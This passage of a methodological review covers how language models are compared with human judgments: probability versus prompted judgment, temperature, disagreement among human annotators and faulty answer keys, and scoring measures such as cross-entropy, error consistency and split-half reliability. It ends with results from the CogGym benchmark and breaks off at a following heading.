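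Leivada and colleagues object that people find judging sentences extremely easy, and that nobody can read sentence probabilities from a person's mind. They therefore see no basis for calling judgment the harder test when comparing models with people. This is a good objection to the claim that small models judge sentences as people do, because failing at a task people find easy is a difference. It is weaker against the claim that small models know more grammar than their answers show. All 13 models were base models, trained only to continue text, with no special training in answering questions. Concluding from their wrong answers that they lack the knowledge would be an example of what Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call auxiliary oversight in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*.

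Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared judging by probability with prompting in 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by probability, while those with 70 billion or more did better when prompted.

The two methods also agreed less than one might expect from their high accuracies. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of around 0.25. If each method picked the right sentence in 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that only to 86.5%. A model's prompted answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Prompting and probability therefore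 seem to draw on partly different knowledge, so neither can simply replace the other.

### Models that reason before they answer

Researchers often no longer have a choice of method, because outsiders cannot access the probabilities of most commercial models. Hu and colleagues already had to rely on prompts for GPT-4. Most leading models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the surprisal of the test sentence would not reflect that reasoning even if researchers could measure it.

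Reasoning can help a model check a sentence, but it can also introduce errors. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked for a judgment typically begin by paraphrasing the sentence, and that the paraphrase often obscures the feature under test. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, found a similar problem in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. When asked to diagram the sentence's structure, the model added a second "met", in effect analyzing a repaired version of the sentence.

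The same model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine but makes no coherent comparison. Rakshit and colleagues' participants had also found a sentence of this type fairly acceptable, but not one with a missing verb. So o3-mini's second error was much like people's judgments, unlike its first. Far stronger models have since replaced o3-mini, so neither error is good evidence about current models.

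Reasoning can also make a model less human-like without making it less accurate. An argument such as "The shop is open, so the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese" is logically valid, but few people would accept it in conversation. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compared models on arguments whose validity and everyday acceptability sometimes differ. When the two differed, ordinary models instructed to work step by step often matched everyday judgments better than reasoning models built from the same base model. On one pattern of argument, the reasoning models almost never matched everyday judgments. Whether this counts as an error depends on the answer key, as it did with the question about the unmowed lawn.

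#### Temperature and repeated answers

The temperature setting can change how stable a model's answers appear. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, sampling at a temperature of 1 yields "yes" 60% of the time, and two answers in a row will differ 48% of the time. Temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "yes" comes up 69% of the time, and near 0 it comes up every time. The model's slight preference for "yes" is the same throughout, but it looks undecided at a temperature of 1 and completely sure near 0. A single answer at temperature 0 doesn't show how slight the preference is. Some developers do not let researchers choose the temperature, and Murphy and colleagues could not set it for o3-mini.

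Researchers can instead sample several answers and report how often each occurs. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) did this for ratings of "if" sentences, collecting five ratings per item from each of four open models. It measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items rather than between repeated ratings of the same item. For acceptability ratings without examples in the prompt, this ranged from 0.75 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.98 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The ratings were much more consistent than random ones would be, but they could still be wrong.

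Noise in single ratings can also hide a human-like pattern. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examined general statements about kinds, such as "Birds lay eggs". Whether people accept one depends on how common the property is within the kind and how strongly the property indicates that kind, and these two factors interact. In the models' judgments, the interaction was weak when the researchers used each model's own ratings of the factors, but clear when they used ratings averaged over people or several models.

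Repetition is more important for reasoning models, because each run can reason differently and reach a different answer. Murphy and colleagues used three runs, which is too few to estimate how often a model gives a particular answer. A model that accepts a sentence in 70% of runs will give the same verdict in all three runs 37% of the time. Estimating that 70% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 runs.

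Many runs of one model are closer to one person answering many times than to a group of people, since the runs share whatever bias the model has. When Dentella, Günther and Leivada counted each model's most frequent answer to a sentence as its judgment, the inconsistency between runs disappeared, but the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%.

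## When people disagree with the answer key or with each other

Nie and colleagues collected 100 answers for each item in ChaosNLI. One item pairs "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" with "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful." Twenty-five people chose entailment, 49 chose neutral and 26 chose contradiction. If the gold label were "neutral", a model that gave that answer would be marked right, although 51 of the 100 people chose something else.

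Researchers call these disagreements human label variation. Some come from errors that a better study would remove, and others from differences in how people read the same text.

### Four reasons why answers differ

People sometimes choose an answer by mistake. Nie and colleagues could estimate how often by mixing in items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Workers had to get five such items right before they could start, and about 40% failed. Later checks removed another 14%. Even so, the average worker's accuracy on the agreed items leveled off at about 92%, so a few stray answers in a hundred are little evidence of real disagreement. The seven people who chose "entailment" for the headphones item may have done so by mistake, but mistakes cannot explain the tourist item, because half the crowd would have had to make one.

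The text may also be ambiguous. "Can be very helpful" could mean that some offices are helpful, which suggests that others are not. It could also mean that such offices are able to help a great deal, which implies nothing about bad ones.

Unclear instructions can cause a different kind of disagreement, in which people agree about the text but answer different questions about it. In an item from CommitmentBank, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, a speaker remarks about an author's books, "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" The test-taker judges the statement "they've ever made a movie," and the gold label is that the text contradicts it. Tedeschi and colleagues object that the speaker doesn't know, so the label should be neutral. The gold label is right if the question is what the speaker believes, and the objection is right if the question is what the conversation establishes. A sentence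 in the instructions saying which question is meant would settle the disagreement. SuperGLUE's crowdworkers scored 95.8 on this task after practicing with corrected examples, so people can evidently learn which question is intended.

Finally, people differ in their knowledge, standards and use of words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Attentive people with clear instructions could still disagree about that.

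The four causes can produce the same split, but they respond to different changes in the study:

| Cause | What to try | What to expect if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Ask the same people again, with attention checks | Many of them change their answers, and the split shrinks |
| Ambiguous text | Rewrite the text so that it has only one reading | People converge on one answer |
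| Unclear instructions | Keep the text and spell out the question | People converge on one answer |
| Differences between people | Ask the same people again, and ask about similar sentences | Each person stays consistent, and the split remains |

For the VariErr dataset, annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI items and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and probably a legitimate alternative if they still accept it.

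*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) found that logical words such as "not," "every" and "most," which are easy to mishandle, explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed across 3,113 ChaosNLI items. The share of errors in the VariErr items was also about the same with and without these words. The tourist item contains none of the words that Choi's program flags as likely to cause trouble.

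### Nine benchmarks checked against people

Ying and colleagues tested how well published answer keys match what people think. They drew 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and other people's beliefs, and recruited 117 people through Prolific. Participants answered by moving a slider from 0 to 100, for example from "definitely not ironic" to "definitely ironic," and used a second slider to show how confident they were. The researchers then converted each rating into an answer and compared it with the key.

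| Task | Options | Answers per item | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 10 | 88% |
| BigToM (beliefs and actions) | 2 | 9.5 | 82% |
| Irony identification | 2 | 9 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 7 | 73% |
| Dark humor detection | 2 | 22 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 11 | 72% |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 3 | 6 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 4 | 53% |
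| Social support | 3 | 11 | 45% |

Average agreement was 69.7%. Ying and colleagues describe the 45% agreement on social support as below chance, but they compare it with 50%, the chance level for two options. They scored this task in three bands (1–33 unsupportive, 34–66 neutral, 67–100 supportive), so random answers would agree with the key about a third of the time. The bands may also have created some of the disagreement, since a person who set the slider at 60 to mean "mildly supportive" counted as answering "neutral."

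People gave the social support item "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average rating of 69.4, just inside the supportive band, but its gold label is "unsupportive." The sentence comes from a dataset about online communities, and participants saw it without the surrounding conversation. If another user had just deleted the quotations, for example, it might be read as a rebuke. The label could therefore be right for the original exchange but wrong for the sentence alone. A model that sees only the sentence has no better grounds for answering "unsupportive" than people do.

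The confidence ratings help interpret answers near the middle of the scale. A rating of 60 could mean that a remark is slightly supportive or that the participant can't tell. People were often highly confident in their intermediate ratings, which suggests that many meant them as judgments of degree. On some irony and fantasy items, participants clustered at both ends of the scale with high confidence, so an average of 50 would describe none of them. Ying and colleagues compare this to the photograph The Dress, which some viewers are sure is blue and black and others are sure is white and gold.

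A forced choice can also hide hesitation. When asked how to respond to a man who advocates his political views in public, almost everyone thought it more ethical to persuade him to change his mind than to beat him to death or imprison people like him. But most rated persuasion only between 50 and 80. A majority vote would show near-unanimous support for persuasion, even though people merely found it the least bad of the three options.

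Confidence ratings cannot separate all four causes, because a reader who notices only one meaning of an ambiguous sentence will be just as confident as a reader with firm views about irony. There are also few answers per item, with only four for each ambiguous story. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, so the 69.7% is not an estimate for benchmarks in general.

### Faulty labels in SuperGLUE

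Some people disagree with a key because the key is wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues read items from SuperGLUE tasks with suspiciously low human scores. In one BoolQ item, the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the gold label for whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true." In MultiRC, the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. For the age at which an art collector died, it marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct but "81" and "80" as incorrect.

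A person who understands these passages will lose points on them. A system can match such labels by luck, through contamination or by learning patterns in the dataset. In CommitmentBank, Tedeschi and colleagues noticed that a statement was usually true if it appeared word for word in the text and false if it followed a phrase such as "don't think."

Not all of Tedeschi and colleagues' objections are convincing. They reject the label "true" for the question of whether a redback spider bite can kill you, because they see no evidence for it in the passage. But according to the passage, nobody has died from a bite since an antivenom became available in 1956, which suggests that people died before then. They also picked their examples by hand rather than counting errors in a random sample, so we can't use their list to estimate how much faulty labels lower human scores.

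They went further with WiC, the task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its makers took example sentences from dictionaries and similar resources, on the assumption that these would clearly separate a word's senses. At a Danish language technology conference in 2022, 25 participants judged six WiC items:

| Word | First use | Second use | Gold label | "Same" | "Different" |
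|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | the line was dead | a dedicated line | same | 11 | 14 |
| fall | fall asleep | she fell to pieces | same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | a depressing picture of life in Poland | no clear picture of himself | different | 18 | 7 |
| love | a mother's love | the theater was her first love | different | 9 | 16 |
| work | this dough does not work easily | work the phones | different | 9 | 16 |
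| take | take sugar in your coffee | a reading was taken | different | 4 | 21 |

The majority contradicted the key on the first three items, although the 14 to 11 vote on "line" could easily be chance. Across all six items, only 52% of answers matched the key, about the same as guessing. People averaged 80% on the 300 items behind WiC's official baseline, so these six are not typical. But they show that some of the 20% of baseline answers that didn't match the key may come from where a dictionary happened to divide an entry.

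### Disagreement that returns with new people

If disagreement about an item were only noise, we wouldn't expect a second group of people to disagree in the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets. They showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

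For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and described the rest in two ways. The first used a single bell curve, which fits if there is one true answer and people scatter around it. The second could use several curves, which fit if people form distinct groups. The researchers then checked which description better predicted the ten ratings, since a second group that had appeared by chance would not help predict them.

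About 20% of the pairs had a second group of ratings with a weight of more than a fifth, and the extra curves generally predicted the new ratings better than a single curve did. More than two sizable groups were rare. On most pairs the ratings clustered around one answer, which gives some support to ordinary answer keys.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found no sign that adding context reduced disagreement. They wanted to test whether people disagree because short sentences leave out details that each reader fills in differently. They collected ratings for single words, for whole sentences containing those words, and for sentences within a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people largely agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal,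 one group decided that picnicking was ruled out, while a smaller group stayed neutral. Longer texts are more tiring, which could account for some of the extra variance.

ChaosNLI has more answers per item, but we can't use it to estimate how common disagreement is in SNLI and MultiNLI, because Nie and colleagues took only contested items from them. The answers to some items are split very evenly. One item describes a person gliding through the air with a huge parachute at sunrise, and exactly half of the hundred people thought it followed that the person was "falling to safety."

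The new majority overturned the old label on 32% of the MultiNLI items and a quarter of the SNLI items. Small panels make such reversals likely. If 60% of people favor one answer and 40% another, a majority of five people will pick the less popular answer 32% of the time, but a majority of a hundred will pick it only about 2% of the time.

The accuracy of models of the time fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Most of the remaining "errors" on these tests were therefore on items where the gold label was close to random, and Nie and colleagues questioned whether it was worth trying to improve on those items.

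### Prescribing an answer or describing readers

A test designer can respond to disagreement in two ways. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set one interpretation and annotators apply it. In descriptive annotation, annotators use their own judgment and the designer records how their answers vary. Tedeschi and colleagues, who take the distinction from a 2022 paper by Röttger and others, consider neither approach better in general, but they ask designers to choose one and document it.

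The choice between a prescriptive and a descriptive approach determines what a disagreement means. A prescriptive guideline for natural language inference might tell annotators to ignore anything that is likely but not certain. If someone then labels the headphones item "entailment", either they made a mistake or the guideline needs clarifying. Under a descriptive approach, the same answer is a finding about how that person reads. Problems arise when designers mix the two by letting people answer as they like and then treating minority answers as wrong.

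Inference tests have had this problem from the start. In formal logic, one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Early test designers used a looser definition, under which a text entails whatever a typical reader would infer is most likely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount the argument that followed, in which Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise limits on how much background knowledge a reader could use, while Christopher Manning wanted a task that felt natural to untrained people. Later datasets such as SNLI mostly followed Manning. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski agree with him, but they point out that "do what humans do" is not a clear target when people give different answers.

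#### When the majority is wrong

Whether a majority can be wrong depends on what makes an answer true. The passage about shower gel determines the answer to its question, so if 90 out of 100 people misread it, those 90 are wrong. The same is true for arithmetic and for questions about what strictly follows from a text.

*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences like "She began the book," which leave the reader to supply an action such as reading or writing. Annotators disagreed about what followed from such sentences, although typically only one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. Someone who pictures a woman reading may not consider that she could be writing, and so wrongly conclude that she must be reading, a mistake that would be preserved by recording the spread of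 answers.

The answers to other questions depend entirely on what speakers accept. "Swat," for example, means what English speakers use it to mean. If nearly all of them applied it only to forceful blows, nothing else could show that they were wrong. A dictionary couldn't, because lexicographers base entries on usage. Tedeschi and colleagues also quote two lexicographers who see "very little agreement about what word senses are." The 18 people who found the same meaning in both uses of "picture" are therefore better evidence against the gold label than 18 people who misread the shower gel passage would be.

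Human answers have the most authority on questions of usage like these, because they help determine which answer is correct. In the shower gel case, they are only evidence of the correct answer, and the passage is better evidence. Even on questions of usage, a particular sample can mislead, because the people in it may not represent other speakers or may answer too quickly. Ordinary speakers perhaps answered too quickly when they rejected sentences that linguists accept.

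All this concerns whether an answer is correct. If researchers want to know whether a model is human-like, people's answers are the standard, even when those answers are wrong.

### Scoring one item with a 60 to 40 split

Suppose a hundred people read "Dana swatted the fly" and answer the question "Did Dana hit it hard?" Sixty answer yes and 40 answer no. Three invented models give different probabilities to "yes," and three measures compare them with people:

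- **Accuracy** checks whether the model's likelier answer is the majority's.
- **Cross-entropy** is the average surprisal of the people's answers under the model's probabilities. For a model that gives "yes" a probability *q*, it is −0.6 log₂ *q* − 0.4 log₂(1 − *q*). The lowest possible value here is 0.97 bits, when *q* is 0.6.
- **Total variation distance** is the share of the probability that would have to move to match the human distribution. With two answers, it is simply the difference between *q* and 0.6.

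| Model | Probability of "yes" | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.45 | wrong | 1.04 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | wrong | 1.52 | 0.40 |

Accuracy ranks model A first and ties B and C. Cross-entropy ranks the models B, C, A, and total variation distance ranks them B, A, C. Model A does worst on cross-entropy because it gave only a 5% probability to an answer that 40 people chose, and each of those answers adds 4.3 bits to its total. Jensen–Shannon distance, which Nie and colleagues used, agrees with cross-entropy in putting C slightly ahead of A (0.35 against 0.37), so even two measures of distance can disagree.

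On Nie and colleagues' SNLI items, the best model depended on the measure. RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy, and BART narrowly had the smallest Jensen–Shannon distance. DistilBERT did best on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ranks models exactly as cross-entropy does, but it had the lowest accuracy of all, 70.2% against RoBERTa-large's 78.7%. All three models are long obsolete, but the choice of measure could still change which model comes out ahead in a comparison today.

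Accuracy is a reasonable choice when some fact makes one answer correct. On the swatting item, where the answer depends on how people use the word, accuracy rewards model A for being nearly certain when people are not. Cross-entropy suits a study in which ignoring a common minority reading would be a serious fault, and total variation distance is the easiest measure to explain. Both require many human answers per item. On the swatting item, two groups of a hundred people would typically differ by 5 or 6 points, and two groups of five by about 25, which is more than the distance between model B and the crowd.

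### How well newer models predict the spread

Later work uses much more advanced models than RoBERTa, but predicting human disagreement remains difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a person whose labels the researchers had held back. In the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Part of that fall is unavoidable because no model can match a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time on an item that splits people 60 to 40. The paper also found that small changes to the prompt altered most models' answers more often on texts that divided people. Models' answers therefore seem to be less stable on many of the texts that people disagree about, but this does not show that models can predict how many people will choose each answer.

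#### The effect of reasoning

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models that reason before answering with the distribution of human answers in ChaosNLI. Reasoning usually moved a model's probabilities closer to the human distribution, even in some cases where accuracy fell. To find out why, they gave each model the reasoning that the others had written. On the MultiNLI items, the choice of reasoning text accounted for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only about 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution, while the choice of model accounted for 83%. The reasoning text thus largely determined which answer ranked first, but the spread of probability over the answers depended mostly on the model reading it.

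These distances are not a good guide to how close the models come to people in absolute terms, because Chen and colleagues divided each answer's raw score by the sum of the scores. This makes the probabilities very even. Raw scores of 20, 18 and 15 become 38%, 34% and 28%, whereas the usual conversion would give about 88%, 12% and less than 1%. The model still mattered far more than the reasoning text in a check that used a version of the usual conversion.

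Models can also state a distribution in words. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared asking models what proportion of annotators would choose a label with sampling ten answers and counting them. On contested items, asking for the proportion worked better in 98% of comparisons. The tasks were hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, so the result may not hold for textual inference.

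Ni and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. The reasoning models came closer to the human proportions in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on contested items. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step usually helped, though. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a single correct answer teaches a model to overlook other defensible ones. Their finding is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, who compared each model with itself before and after reasoning, not two kinds of training.

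#### Groups and individuals

Even a perfect prediction of a 60 to 40 split doesn't show whether 60 people are sure of one answer and 40 of the other, or all hundred are wavering. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, therefore set two tasks, predicting the distribution of labels for each item and predicting which label a particular annotator would choose. The second task tests whether a system has picked up an individual's consistent habits, such as a strict standard for calling something ironic.

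The broadest comparison is *SimBench* (2025), which tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human behavior. Even the best models had limited ability to predict how groups of people respond, and models did worse when simulating a specific demographic group. Larger models did better, but the usual training that makes models helpful involved a trade-off with their ability to reproduce diverse opinions. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in *SimBench* and may predict groups better, but higher accuracy against an answer key would not by itself show that they do.

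## Comparing patterns of answers instead of total scores

Suppose a person and a model each get 90 out of 100 items right. Their total scores don't show whether they missed nearly the same ten items or ten completely different ones, so researchers have to compare the answers item by item to find out whether the model is human-like.

### Error consistency

If the person and the model made their errors independently, both would be right on 81% of the items (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Their results would match on 82% of the items by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring how far the observed match exceeds this figure, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

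error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

This is Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong. With ten errors each, the result depends only on how many errors the two share:

| Shared errors | Both right | Only one right | Observed match | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 18 | 82% | 0 |
| 8 | 88 | 4 | 96% | 0.78 |
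| 10 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

With one shared error, the number expected by chance, error consistency is (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0. With eight, it is (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.78. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two accuracies are equal, error consistency is the share of items (here 78%) on which the model would have to copy the person's result, right or wrong, if it answered independently on the rest.

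The interpretation fails when the accuracies differ. Suppose the person gets 80 of 100 items right and the model gets 98. Even if the person also missed both of the items the model missed, error consistency would be only 0.15. If the model made no errors, it would be 0 regardless of which items the person missed. A low value for a very accurate model may therefore mean only that the model made few errors. Klein and colleagues recommend tests on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%, which rules out many older comprehension tests for current models.

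They also recommend at least 1,000 items, far more than most people will answer in one sitting. With 100 items and ten errors each, two test-takers whose errors were unrelated would share three or more errors by chance about 6% of the time, which would give them an error consistency of at least 0.22.

#### What people and models have in common

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition. On 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency was 0.33 between people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, then a standard image model. It was 0.71 between two image models with quite different designs. All these models are now long out of date. When Klein and colleagues added margins of error to later results of this kind, they could still confirm the gap between people and image models, but not most of the differences among the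 models.

Because the error consistency between people is 0.33, a model does not need a value near 1 to be as consistent with a person as another person is. The value also complicates the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy. Two people who reasoned identically, and whose only errors were occasional clicks on the wrong button, would have an error consistency near 0. Shared errors are also not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy, because different strategies can produce the same answers.

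*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) also found little overlap between the questions that people and AI agents answered correctly. It tested both with questions about a collection of 800 PDF files, which the agents searched and read on their own. The best agents were as accurate as people, but the kappa between people and agents was only 0.06 to 0.24.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 much newer models 544 elementary problems. The models tended to score higher in the categories where people scored lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). But the researchers had chosen problems that at least one model in an earlier group got wrong, and discarded those that too many people failed. More than half of the problems also involve images, so the correlation is a poor guide to tests of reading in general.

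One counterexample is *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), an experiment on everyday reasoning in which changing a single word in a problem raised or lowered accuracy in both people and models. People's accuracy the first time they saw the problems correlated at 0.60 with their accuracy the second time, so many of their errors were not random slips.

#### Which wrong answer

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that error consistency records only whether an answer was right. If the gold label is "entailment", a person who chooses "neutral" and a model that chooses "contradiction" count as matching because both are wrong.

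*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that when people and models both failed to repeat the same string of digits, they often failed in different ways, a difference that total scores don't capture. In one set-up, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically reproduced the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely did.

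With multiple-choice questions, researchers can check whether models and people tend to choose the same wrong options. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found a moderate correlation between the probabilities that models gave to wrong options and how often students chose them. Small models made more mistakes than large ones, but their probabilities matched the students' choices about as well as the large models' did.

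### The best fit a model could reach

Many tests of human-likeness use ratings, which have no wrong answers. Researchers usually correlate the model's average answer to each item with people's average answer. Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the average of, say, 40 people is only an estimate of what people in general would say, and another 40 people would give slightly different averages.

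Split-half reliability shows how large this effect is. To calculate it for ratings, researchers randomly split the participants into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings across items. They usually repeat this for many random splits and average the results.

Suppose the averages from two halves of 20 people correlate at 0.80. About 80% of the variance in each half's averages then comes from real differences between items and 20% from noise, a ratio of 4 to 1. A model, however, is compared with the averages of all 40 people. Doubling the number of people halves the noise variance, which raises the ratio to 8 to 1 and the reliability to 8/9, or 0.89. The Spearman–Brown correction gives the same result directly from the split-half correlation *r*:

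corrected reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89

With 160 people, the ratio would be 32 to 1 and the reliability 0.97. The reference approaches 1 as more people take part but never reaches it.

How a model should compare with this figure depends on whether it reproduces the noise in human data, as Courrieu, Brand-D'Abrescia and colleagues (2010) explain in *Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models*. A model that perfectly simulates another group of 40 people, noise included, should correlate with the real group at 0.89. A model that predicts the true averages without noise should do better, because only the human data are noisy. Its *squared* correlation should be 0.89, which makes the correlation itself 0.94. If a model's fit is well above the expected value, the model has probably learned chance features of that sample.

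Models can look more human than people if the human baseline isn't corrected for splitting the group in half. *DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared image-and-text models with children and adults on language tasks. In one task, toddlers heard a word and looked at one of two pictures. The distance between two random halves of the toddlers was 0.010, while two models were 0.009 and 0.008 from the toddlers. Tan and colleagues note that their human baseline is too pessimistic because they did not make this correction.

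### CogGym

*CogGym*, whose results came out in September 2026, is the broadest comparison of this kind. It includes 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly about everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, what someone knows, or what a remark implies. Of these experiments, 91 use text, 82 use images and 85 use video. *CogGym* tested 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, running each model ten times on each item.

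The team wrote each experiment as a single specification that generates both a web page for human participants and a prompt for models, so people and models get the same instructions, materials and answer options. An AI agent drafted the specifications, and researchers checked them against the original studies.

The main measure is R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's average answers. For multiple-choice items, the researchers used the share of people and the share of model runs that chose each option.

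| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R², human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| R², random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Distance between distributions, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distance between distributions, human reference | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distance between distributions, random answers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest R² in all three columns. The human reference for text covers only the 80 experiments with enough individual answers, but the best model scored 0.60 on those, so the difference in coverage hardly matters. The reference is also conservative, because the team squared the corrected reliability. A perfect predictor of the true averages could reach about 0.96, by the reasoning of Courrieu and colleagues.

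Among the open models, larger ones fit people's answers better. After the team controlled for size, newer models did not fit the text experiments significantly better than older ones. Overall, fit improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics and programming tests over the same two years.

In two experiments, models' answers fit people's answers poorly. In the first, a man who has bought a laptop is asked whether it was expensive and replies, "It cost $51." People put only about 19% of their probability on a price of exactly $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in every run. In the second, participants saw that an unknown program had produced 15, 39 and 35, and judged whether it was likely to produce 41. About two of 11 people said yes, while Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes every time because all the numbers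 were odd.

#### Distance between answer distributions

*CogGym* also compares the whole spread of answers. For multiple-choice items, it uses a Jensen–Shannon measure like the one Nie and colleagues applied to inference labels. For sliders, it uses the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If half of the people choose 60 on a 100-point slider, the other half choose 80, and the model always chooses 70, every answer has to move 10 points, so the distance is 0.10 of the scale. Total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, because no person chose exactly 70.

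On text, the best models came within 0.10 of the human distribution, and two random halves of the participants came within 0.05 of each other. But the models' distributions came from the prompt that asks them to estimate a group's answers, not from answering as participants.

When models answered the same question repeatedly, their answers varied less than people's. The spread was 72% of the human spread for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. Using repeated answers instead of an estimate raised Gemini's median distance on text from 0.11 to 0.29, about as bad as random answers.

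Repeated runs of a model are more like one person answering many times than like a group, so a narrow spread in the model's answers is not in itself a departure from human behavior. *CogGym* has no data on how much one person's repeated answers vary.

#### A fresh group of people

A low R² could also come from unreliable human data or from mistakes in converting the experiments. To check, the team reran 15 randomly chosen experiments on Prolific with 521 participants (anyone who took part in two experiments counts twice). The new averages matched the originals with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the five text experiments alone, the figures were 0.89 and 0.69.

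This is a more demanding reference than split halves, because the new participants came from a different sample and used the converted version of the experiment. Most of the new groups also had only about 30 people, which lowers their match with the original participants. The new participants still matched the original ones better than the model did on average, so faulty data or conversion cannot explain most of the gap. In three of the 15 experiments, all with images or video, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new participants did.

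#### Whether models diverge because they are better

A model's answers could differ from people's because the model reasons better. *CogGym* rejects this explanation, but only 11 of its 258 experiments have reported accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini tended to match people's answers better on experiments where it was more accurate relative to them (a correlation of 0.72, with an uncertainty range of 0.19 to 0.93).

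This is reasonable evidence that superior accuracy did not cause Gemini's misfit on these 11 experiments. We can infer little from it about current models, because developers have released much stronger ones since April 2026. A model that scored 95% where people score 79% would have to answer many items differently from people.

Most of the other experiments have no answer key, so accuracy cannot settle the question for them. One could still argue that some of the models' answers are more defensible than people's because, for example, the speaker did say that the laptop cost $51.

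### CogBattery

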